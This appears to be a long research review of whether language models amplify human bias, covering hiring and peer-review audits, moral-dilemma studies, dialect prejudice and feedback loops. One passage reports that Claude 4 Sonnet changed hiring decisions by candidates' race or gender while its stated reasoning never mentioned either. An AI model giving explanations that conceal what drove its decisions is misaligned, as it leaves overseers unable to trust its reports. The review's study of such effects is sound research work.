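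To see which jobs the models matched with women, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cutoff until it chose the woman for half of the jobs. Most models still chose women for lower-paid jobs. The jobs for which Llama-3.1 chose women advertised about 9% less pay than the jobs for which it chose men, and for Ministral the difference was about 57%. One older model, Llama-3, chose women for better-paid jobs.

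The two studies have opposite main findings, but both suggest that occupational stereotypes affect the models' choices, on top of any general preference for men or women. The models Rozado tested favored women in every profession, but more strongly in those with a larger share of women. The models in the Indian study tended to choose women for personal care jobs and men for construction jobs.

Changing the task can even reverse the direction of a model's bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored women when An and colleagues had it score résumés, but it favored men by 1.92 percentage points when Gao and colleagues had it answer yes or no in a paired audit. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. Still, an employer who read only one of these studies could easily correct for the wrong bias.

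### Are the gaps wider than employers' gaps?

Most of these audits lack the close human comparison that evidence of amplification requires.

| Audit | The model's task | Who it favored | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | White and male names, but Black names when names were equally common | None |
| An and colleagues | Score one résumé from 0 to 100 | Women; most models marked down Black men | Earlier research, in general terms |
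| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose Mr. X or Ms. X for a job | Men, in most models | Employers' gender stereotypes in job advertisements |
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Women | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to one candidate | White and male names in the oldest model; Black and female names in most newer ones | A field experiment with similar applications |

In the Indian study, the words in job advertisements that made Llama-3.1 more likely to choose a woman overlapped modestly with words that earlier research had linked to employers' preference for women. This suggests that the model's choices reflect some of the same stereotypes as those employers' choices, but not that they reflect them more strongly.

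In the human baseline for the remaining audit, by Gao and colleagues, employers favored White names by 1.6 percentage points. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo had a wider gap in the same direction, so it is the only one of the 14 models that could have amplified the employers' racial bias. Llama-3.1-8B had the widest gap, 3.01 points, but it favored Black names. GLM-5.1 also favored Black names, by as much as the employers favored White names. The other 11 models had smaller gaps than the employers, four of them too small to distinguish from zero.

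The gender gaps were sometimes larger. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender significantly favored women, and Claude 3 Haiku did so by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training reversed the older pattern and that later methods brought models closer to neutral. Models that favored Black names also tended to favor women, as one would expect if the same training had caused both. Differences in training could also help explain why Wilson and Caliskan, who tested embedding models trained mainly to match documents, got such different results. But Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023 and didn't compare any model before and after post-training, so their explanation remains a guess.

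### Adding the company's name

Short profiles and simple instructions may also make models look fairer than they are in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with a simple test in which models answered yes or no to real résumés from information technology workers. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, and the gaps were close to zero. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

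The warnings stopped working when the prompt included Meta's description. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in their interview rates, and the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Wherever racial or gender gaps appeared, they favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

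The racial gap disappeared in the three commercial models when they reasoned before answering, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the models' explanations one at a time would not have revealed this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

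These gaps are several times larger than the 1.6 points in the field experiment, although the figures come from different jobs and résumés. If the gaps carried over to real hiring, models would treat people more unequally than employers do, but in the opposite direction. It is unclear whether they would, because the prompts generally had no detailed job description, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable racial difference when they tested newer models with a disguised audit.

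### Editing the model's internal representations

Since warnings in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Traits such as gender often correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving along the direction makes the text look more "male" or more "female" to later layers. The researchers used a method called affine concept editing:

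1. They gave the model invented scenarios about White and Black candidates and calculated the average activation for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to get a direction, $u$, with a length of 1.
3. They found the point halfway between the two groups along that direction, $b$.
4. While the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation to that halfway point.

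They did the same for gender. For a single direction, the edit turns an activation $v$ into

$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the activation's position along the direction. If White candidates averaged 3 on this scale and Black candidates 1, the halfway point would be 2. An activation at 2.7 would move to 2, and so would one at 0.8. Everything at right angles to the direction would stay the same.

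In the four edited open models, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or from a mostly White university, such as Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, the models favored candidates linked to the Black colleges, a bias that removing names would not have prevented.

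The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.10 points for Mistral Small but by 3.71 for the smaller of two Gemma-3 models. It also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have. And it removes only the directions that someone has looked for, so a model edited for race and gender could still discriminate by age or disability.

### Models that can't tell candidates apart

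A gap of zero is reassuring only if the model can recognize a good candidate. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, argues that some models look fair because they barely evaluate anyone, which he calls the "illusion of neutrality". He tested the free versions of eight chatbots, some in both a fast and a slow mode. First he had them rate three fictional résumés from 1 to 100, with 18 different names and with the name removed. Then he had them rate the nameless résumés for jobs the candidates were not applying for.

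Grok's fast version seemed almost perfectly fair on two of the three résumés. On average, it gave all six combinations of race and gender the same score as the nameless version. But it did hardly any better at matching people to jobs than someone who hadn't read the résumés. These are the ratings that two chatbots gave for a position as a human resources manager:

| Candidate's background | ChatGPT, fast version | Grok, fast version |
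|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Call centers and banking | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

An employer who chose Grok for its fairness would have got a tool that approved nearly everyone. Grok was not completely fair either, since on the third résumé every group scored between 0.6 and 4.8 points lower than the same résumé without a name.

The same results show that a model can distinguish between résumés without discriminating between groups. ChatGPT's fast version was the best of the 13 versions at recognizing relevant experience, and on the two résumés where Grok looked fair, the average score ChatGPT's fast version gave each group stayed within 1.6 points of its score for the same résumé without a name. The test used only three résumés and one prompt, and the chatbots date from mid-2025. Checking whether a model can distinguish between résumés is easy, but few audits do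 it. Wilson and Caliskan did confirm that their models rated résumés as more similar to jobs in the same occupation.

Webster's objection also applies to the most reassuring results from Gao and colleagues. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers within only 547 of 24,024 pairs, so its racial gap could not have exceeded 2.3 points. It may have ignored the names and judged the qualifications, or it may have given nearly everyone the same answer. An audit that compares only otherwise identical profiles can't distinguish these possibilities.

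### Papers from famous universities

When models judge people's work, they also seem to favor some institutions more consistently than they favor any race or gender. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They attributed each paper to an invented author at one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities, without changing the paper itself. All nine models favored the highly ranked universities. Among accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher score to the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7.4%, with ties in the rest. Gender effects were smaller and differed in direction between models.

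Some reviews stated the reason openly. One read, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." By contrast, the explanations for the hiring decisions that Karvonen and Marks examined never mentioned race or gender. Developers have put much more effort into teaching models not to judge people by race or gender than by university. That might explain both differences, but neither study tested it.

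The effect can be small. For *Prestige over merit* (2026), Howell, Wang and colleagues collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers recently published in PNAS, a leading scientific journal. Attributing a paper to a little-known public university instead of Harvard or Stanford lowered its quality score by about 1% when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. Average differences by race and gender were 0.3% or less. All ten papers had already passed peer review, so few were close to rejection. Prestige could matter more for borderline submissions, where a small difference in score can change the decision, as it can near a hiring cutoff.

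People have this bias too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for authors from top institutions. But no people reviewed the model's manuscripts in their own study, and the researchers write that they can't tell whether the model amplifies, mirrors or weakens the human bias.

They did find an exaggerated stereotype when they had another OpenAI model invent CVs for the same authors. In those CVs, 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women had tenure. Among full-time teaching staff at US colleges, the figures are 53.7% and 40.8%, so the invented gap was nearly twice the real one. Yet gender made almost no difference to the average review. The two tasks used different models, but the results suggest that stereotypes in a model's writing may not predict how it will score people.

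### What rounding hides

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also looked for preferences that don't show up in a final score. A model that rates papers from 1 to 10 assigns a probability to each number, and the "hard" rating is the number it settles on. The "soft" rating is the average of all ten numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{soft rating}=\sum_{r=1}^{10} r\,P(r)$$

Suppose a model gives a paper a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7. Its hard rating is 6 and its soft rating is 6.4. If listing a more prestigious university changes the chances to 55% and 45%, the soft rating rises to 6.45, but the hard rating is still 6.

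For Ministral 8B, the two ratings look very different. Among accepted papers:

| Rating | Highly ranked university scored higher | Lower-ranked university scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Soft | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |

When ties are left out, the highly ranked university won 74% of the hard comparisons and 72% of the soft ones, so the preference was about equally lopsided in both. The soft ratings broke the ties, and because Macharla Vasu and colleagues rounded them to two decimal places, a difference of 0.01 counted as a win. They read the soft ratings as evidence of a much stronger hidden bias, which post-training may have masked without removing. The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because any whole-number scale would hide differences that small, whatever training the model had received.

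The hidden differences would start to influence which papers were accepted if a conference ranked papers by their soft ratings or averaged many model reviews. An auditor should therefore test the kind of score that the organization uses to make decisions.

### "A person from China"

The largest reported effect of an author's identity is on how models rate opinions. In a study published in *Science Advances* in November 2025, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich (UZH) had four models write statements on 24 controversial topics and then evaluate them, producing 192,000 assessments. According to UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the models' evaluations agreed with one another more than 90% of the time when the prompt gave no source. When the prompt attributed the same text to "a person from China", all four models rated it lower, including DeepSeek, which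 is Chinese. On topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's ratings fell by up to 75%.

A preprint of the study, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), describes the ratings as scores from 0 to 1 for how far a model agreed with a statement. It compares "a person from China" with plain "a person", so the drop isn't just a reaction to having a human author. Disagreeing with a political statement is different from grading it as badly written, so the result is a reason to test essay graders and content moderators for the same effect, but it doesn't show that they have it. It also doesn't show whether human readers would have reacted less strongly.

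Hiding who wrote a paper is the obvious remedy for bias about authors, but deleting the names may not be enough. Howell and colleagues point out that hiding authorship should be easier with a model, which receives only the text, than with people, who often recognize a colleague's work. In their experiment, though, GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers, because earlier versions or news coverage had been in its training data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognizing them.

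## Do models' moral and character judgments lean further than people's?

They do in one respect. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that models favored doing nothing even more strongly than people did when given the same moral dilemmas. This shows that models can amplify a cognitive bias, but not that they amplify prejudice. Other studies have found that models treat social groups differently in dilemmas and character judgments. Few of these studies had people judge the same cases, and some results reversed when researchers changed only the labels on the answers.

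### A preference for doing nothing

The first of Cheung and colleagues' four studies compared a representative US sample of 285 people with four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) on 22 dilemmas. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good (for example, whether to save water in a drought). The other 13 were moral dilemmas, which set costs and benefits against a moral rule (for example, whether to allow medically assisted suicide).

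In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the participants. Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. The models preferred inaction whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so following moral rules doesn't explain the bias.

The models were also more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, but some of that altruism may come from the same preference for inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing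 nothing.

The second study, with 474 new participants, found that most of the models also leaned toward "no" on both of two opposite wordings of the same dilemma. For example, if you are on an important call when your roommate needs help, answering "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?" should mean answering "yes" to "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" In the third study, which had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

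Only part of this is amplification. In the moral dilemmas, people preferred inaction and the models preferred it more. Dolan reports that people showed no bias toward inaction or "no" in the Reddit dilemmas, so the models' preference for inaction was new there. The models' bias toward "no" was also new, since Cheung and colleagues did not find it in people.

Inaction isn't always bad advice. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many cognitive biases help people make good decisions, so anyone who wants to correct a model's biases must first decide which ones it should keep. A model that reverses its advice when someone rewords the question is harder to defend than one that favors inaction.

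### What chatbot training added

The fourth study looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases, which suggests that they come from chatbot training rather than from the original training text or fine-tuning in general.

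Cheung and colleagues argue that developers can't detect such biases by asking people how much they like a model's answers. A rater who sees only one wording of a question can't know that the model would contradict itself on the other. But the evidence comes from one family of models and doesn't apply to every kind of bias. In the checkpoints that Yahia and colleagues examined, stereotypes arose early in pre-training and changed little afterward.

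### Inaction, or just the word "no"?

A model that often answers "no" can seem to prefer inaction, because "no" usually means leaving things as they are. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to measure omission bias independently of how a question is framed. They wrote two versions of each of 218 scenarios. In one scenario, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, the question is whether you will tell a waiting friend to kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop the friend.

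Someone who wants the deer put down should answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who doesn't should answer "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues counted "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. These are the results for six of the 13 models they tested:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
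| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that contradicted itself at random would make both kinds of contradiction about equally often, so the difference between the first two columns shows which way a model leans. Ten of the 13 models leaned toward "no". The exceptions were Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was one of the models in Cheung and colleagues' study.

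But this test doesn't separate a bias toward inaction from a bias toward the word "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. Researchers could separate the two by adding questions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

The rates also overstate how common the problem is in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios where a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers. On average, the eight models in their main test answered "no" to both about 30% of the time on those scenarios and 17% of the time on a random sample of all the usable ones. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether models do this more often than people.

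When the eight models reasoned step by step before answering, the average rate of "no" to both fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, while "yes" to both rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. This removed the average lean toward "no", but the models still gave contradictory answers in more than a quarter of the scenarios. Giving a tentative answer first and then arguing against it instead increased the rate of "no" to both, which reached 40.4%.

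### Separating the word from the verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) breaks the lean toward "no" into components, using 20 dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million answers. Each question asked either whether the model approved of a course of action or whether it opposed it, and listed either "yes" or "no" as the first option. The score runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes", and a model that answers the two questions consistently scores zero.

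Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's results imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two is the pull of the word "no", and half the difference is the pull of the option's position:

$$\frac{-0.91+(-0.49)}{2}=-0.70\qquad\qquad\frac{-0.91-(-0.49)}{2}=-0.21$$

Most of this model's apparent moral caution therefore came from favoring a particular word, and some came from favoring whichever option was last. Reasoning moved its original score 0.70 points closer to zero.

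GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, scored only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary test. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied what each letter stood for. Luna then showed a bias of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed, so it tended to approve when asked if it approved and to oppose when asked if it opposed. In a yes-or-no test, such a bias can cancel out a bias against the word "yes".

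The counts in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) don't support its conclusion that models favor "no" in English whatever it means. Braun asked five models about legal texts. When the question was neutral, GPT-4o chose the first of two options 2,129 times. When the question was "Do you disagree that...?", "no" meant the first option, so consistent answers would have included 2,129 "no"s, but GPT-4o gave 1,476. The other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. Braun had instead compared the "no"s with the number of times the models had chosen the second option. Under each yes/no wording, the models chose the first option less often than they had under the neutral one, perhaps because the neutral question had favored whatever came first.

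Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, and two other models sorted the answers, agreeing on 99.3% of them. Across the dilemmas, the decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the same models' ratings on numerical scales. The models thus have fairly stable views on these dilemmas, which a forced "yes" or "no" can hide. However, a correlation can't rule out a lean that shifts every answer by the same amount. Huang also measured whether models favored good outcomes over moral rules, not whether they favored inaction.

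Cheung and colleagues' finding that models prefer inaction is more robust than their finding that models lean toward "no". The preference for inaction appeared in old and new dilemmas, in reworded questions and with several ways of prompting. Some models lean toward "no", but others have no lean or lean toward "yes", so it isn't safe to assume it in an untested model.

### The self-driving car

The Moral Machine dilemmas, unlike those of Cheung and colleagues, test how models treat social groups. They come from an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The options differ in the number of people and in their age, sex, fitness and social status. The experiment's creators collected about 40 million decisions and estimated how much each trait changed the chance of being spared.

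Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put Moral Machine scenarios to four models. Like people, most of the models spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but they tended to be more uncompromising. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that some of these results were fragile, which weakens the evidence for amplification.

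They first reproduced the result for Llama 2, a small open model, with 50,000 scenarios. Then they relabeled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", without changing the scenarios. The model either gave an unusable answer or almost always chose "(B)", and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed. Swapping the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" also changed the results substantially.

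A model's preference for a label can be mistaken for a preference for a group, as can the effect of candidate order in a hiring audit. If a model always chooses "(B)" and the option that spares the younger people has that label in 60% of the scenarios, the model will seem to favor the young by 60 to 40. Oh and Demberg found such an imbalance in Takemoto's scenarios. When they balanced the scenarios, some models chose at random on several traits. The models did much better on questions with a clear right answer, so the weakness was specific to dilemmas.

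Random ordering removes that imbalance, but it can't make a model weigh the scenarios if the model mostly responds to labels. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) used random ordering to present 6,500 scenarios to several models in ten languages. The models' preferences varied between languages and often differed greatly from people's. Llama 3, for instance, preferred saving fewer people to saving more, which is the opposite of what people prefer and so can't be an amplification of their preference.

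More recent models may be closer to people's judgments. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) covered 52 models and found that larger and proprietary ones were closer, although updating a model didn't reliably bring it closer. People who took part in the Moral Machine also favored some groups over others, so a model that matches them isn't necessarily fair.

Cheung and colleagues' participants were American. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's and Claude's answers to 12 scenarios with answers collected earlier from 1,675 Iranian bilinguals. Depending on the scenario, both models either chose the best overall outcome or followed a moral rule, so neither fits the common belief that AI coldly maximizes benefits.

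### One seat in the boat

Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI’s Ethical Dilemmas*, tested protected traits more directly. They gave nine models four dilemmas: whom to drive home on a snowy night, whom to rescue from the sea, whom to throw out of a sinking balloon and whom to hit with a car. The people differed only in one or two traits, such as race, age, gender or disability. Each model answered 50 times for every set of people in every dilemma, which produced 50,400 answers across all the models.

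All nine models favored some groups. The five open models showed stronger preferences for marginalized groups, while the four closed ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to favor mainstream groups. Preferences were stronger when the people differed in two traits at once.

Some of these preferences aren't prejudice. Driving a disabled person home through the snow may be a response to greater need, and many people would rescue a child before an adult, but choosing by race has no such justification. The prompts also forced a choice without other information, so a lopsided result may reflect only a slight preference, as with "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". Xu and colleagues didn't test people, so their study shows that the models are biased but can't show that they amplify human bias.

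### Character judged from dialect

A well-known claim that models are more prejudiced than people comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English and matching texts in standard American English, without mentioning race. For each text, they measured how strongly the model associated the writer with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

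The adjectives came from a series of studies begun in 1933, in which American students chose the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of Black Americans those studies recorded, and most resembled the oldest ones. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about Black people, the associations were much more positive. Training on human feedback widened this difference by improving the direct answers without removing the hidden prejudice.

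The dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical murder trials. They chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who spoke African American English and 22.8% of those who spoke standard English.

The comparison with people is loose because the students judged a group by name, while the models judged an unnamed writer from a text. People reading the same texts might also have reacted more harshly than the students did when asked openly about race. The study is therefore strong evidence that these models had a hidden prejudice, but weaker evidence that they were more prejudiced than people. All five models are now old, so their scores can't replace tests of current ones.

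### Politicians, countries and companies

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), the largest audit in this area, inserts the names of politicians, countries or companies into about 1,000 sentences written for each task, instead of using dilemmas. It collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 open models in three languages. One sentence described an ambitious plan whose "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". The right label is "not credible" whether the plan came from Sweden or Algeria, so if changing the name changes the model's answer, the model is biased.

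For each sentence, they turned the model's label probabilities into a score $s$, with higher scores for more favorable labels. They then subtracted the average score across all the names, $\mu$, and divided by the standard deviation, $\sigma$:

$$\delta=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A name's overall score is its average $\delta$ across sentences and tasks. A positive score means the models judged the name more favorably than other names.

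| Favored group | Score | Less favored group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians of the left and center | +0.040 | Politicians of the right and far right | −0.052 |
| Female politicians | +0.075 | Male politicians | −0.019 |
| Western countries | +0.277 | Countries in the Global South | −0.053 |
| Western companies | +0.045 | Companies in the Global South | −0.023 |

Scores also depended on the task. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 when the question was whether a country had broken international law. On leadership, the ten politicians with the highest scores were all women, though women made up about a fifth of the list. This contrasts with the model-written reference letters, which described men as more agentic. But famous politicians have reputations, so the result is little evidence of how models judge women who aren't well known.

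These patterns are more robust than the Moral Machine results. Their direction stayed the same across four prompt formats, including one that replaced word labels with numbers, and bias scores from the invented sentences closely matched those from real news, tweets and financial texts. The audit shows that models give a name more weight than the evidence in the text, but it has no human baseline, so it can't show whether human analysts would do so less.

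Elbouanani and colleagues also report that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the average size of the bias from 0.432 to 0.346, and that larger models had more bias than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076). Both effects were small. The first result is uncertain because the paper gives the same two averages for a different measure, variation between languages.

The formula also hides the size of a bias. Suppose there are only two names, and one model gives them scores of 0.51 and 0.49 on every sentence while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The second model's bias is 40 times as large, but dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into +1 and −1. The averages therefore mostly reflect how consistently a model favors the same names rather than how much a name changes its answers, and larger models may simply be more consistent.

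This could help explain why the audit's findings on model size seem to conflict with other research. In all three families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model answered "no" to both versions of a dilemma less often, with the biggest drop in Llama 3.1, from 49.1% to 11.0%. In the Moral Machine study of 52 models, larger models' judgments were also closer to people's. A larger model might give contradictory answers less often and still favor Sweden over Syria more consistently.

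## Does bias grow when outputs are reused or one model judges everywhere?

Bias can grow through three separate processes, and evidence for one gives little support for the others. First, a model that makes many decisions can learn false generalizations about groups from its own early results. Second, developers can train new models on text or labels that older models produced. Third, when many institutions use one system, its errors can affect the same people at every institution. Researchers have tested the first process in a hiring game, the second in experiments on small models, and the third using records from a real hiring tool.

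### Four invented groups

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, put language models through a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people:

1. The model plays a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki.
2. It sees a list of 20 jobs in four categories, which differ in how warm and how competent people think the workers are. Doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors are examples of the four.
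3. In each of 40 rounds, one job opens and one person from each village applies. The model knows nothing else about the applicants.
4. The model picks someone, learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so.

Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this. Since the groups are equally able, a lasting link between a village and a kind of job is a bias.

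To measure such links, Wu and colleagues used entropy, which shows how evenly a group's jobs are spread over the four categories:

$$H(p_g)=-\sum_j p_{gj}\log_2 p_{gj}$$

Here $p_{gj}$ is the share of group $g$'s jobs that fall in category $j$. Entropy is 2 when the jobs are spread evenly and 0 when they all fall in one category. The segregation score is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, so it would be 1 if every group had half its jobs in each of two categories. Wu and colleagues played 30 games with each model and prompt. The human scores came from an earlier experiment in which 200 people played this version.

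| Who chose | Segregation score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, and chance rarely spreads ten jobs evenly. A score of 0.84 would mean about three-quarters of a group's jobs were in one category, and 1.39 would mean about 90%, if the group's other jobs were spread evenly. Only Qwen's score was close enough to the human score for chance to explain the difference.

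The bias grows out of early luck. Suppose the model gives the first doctor's job to an applicant from the village of Tufa. The hire will probably succeed, so the model picks a Tufa applicant for the next doctor's job too, and applicants from the other villages never get a chance to do equally well. Repeating the choice loses no points, because nobody else would have done better, so the score doesn't reveal the mistake. People do this too, but most of the models did it more strongly.

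### A new bias, not an inherited one

The models had no stereotypes about these invented groups to copy, and a village that supplied the doctors in one game might supply the janitors in the next. Wu and colleagues measured how much a group's jobs differed between games, with higher scores for larger differences. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47.

The pattern changed when the experiment used real groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and jobs stereotypically associated with them. GPT-4o, answering directly, still segregated the groups heavily, with a score of 1.52. But its score for differences between games fell from 0.56 to 0.14, because the same groups kept getting the same jobs. So the model mostly reproduced existing stereotypes here, rather than creating a new bias as it did with invented groups.

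Claude Sonnet 4 may be a partial exception. When it answered directly, its score for differences between games was 0.30, the lowest of any model with the invented groups. Wu and colleagues also pooled 400 first choices, made before any feedback, for each model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's segregation score on these was 0.23. Chance would produce only about 0.02 with 400 choices divided evenly among the groups, so this model may have started with some preference. Wu and colleagues considered the score unremarkable because they compared it with 0.25, the score for random choice in games of 40 choices.

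### Why newer models did worse

Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. But newer models do better on BBQ, a standard test of stereotypes that asks one question at a time, so a developer who relied on such a test could choose the model most likely to form new biases during use. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results, which backfires when those results are mostly luck. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

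The game probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary hiring. A 90% success rate leaves little to gain from trying anyone new, and segregation fell when Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to 10%. It also fell when the model had more information about each person. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education reduced the score by an average of 0.70, while adding hair color and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. Résumés contain far more relevant information than that. But Claude and Gemini still scored around 0.7 with age and education included.

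The models' parameters don't change during the game. The models learn only from the record of earlier rounds in the conversation, so an employer could break the feedback loop by starting a new conversation for each vacancy. The risk is greater for AI agents that keep a memory of past decisions.

Wu and colleagues also report that models failed to find real differences between villages. When each village was best at one category of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%, two models named the best village only 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the test was very hard, because in 40 rounds even someone who tried every village equally would see each one only two or three times per category, far too few to tell a 90% success rate from 85%.

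### Fairness as an instruction and as a reward

Adding "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the prompt had limited and inconsistent effects, as did telling the model that it valued equality or that the city valued diversity. Raising the temperature did not significantly improve results in three of the four models tested.

A reward for diverse hiring worked much better. On top of the point for a successful hire, the model could earn a bonus of

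$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people from the same village it had already hired in that category of job. The first Tufa doctor earns a full extra point, the second half a point and the tenth a tenth of a point. Choosing someone from a new village then earns more than repeating a past success. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini segregated less than random choice would, and less than people offered the same bonus.

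Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how concrete the incentive was. A model told to be fair can still pick whichever group has succeeded before, since that may look like judging on results. The bonus discourages this repetition. It also directly rewards the even spread that the segregation score measures, so the improvement shows that models can follow a clear target but doesn't show that they have become less prone to stereotyping. When the researchers made each group truly better at one kind of job, the bonus lowered the success rate. A US employer who scored real applicants by race in this way would also risk a claim of disparate treatment.

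### Training on the output of older models

Bias can also build up from one model to the next. Suppose people use a model to label their photographs and post them online with the labels, and a developer later collects the posts to train another model. Any bias the first model added is then part of the second model's training data. Reference letters, reviews and biographies written by models can enter training data in the same way.

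*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows that this loop is stable if each model's outputs are about as biased as its training data. Its example is a set of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, two-thirds of them labeled as nurses. A model that always guesses the majority label adds only photographs labeled as nurses to the next dataset, which raises their share. A model that picks labels in proportion to the data keeps the share at two-thirds.

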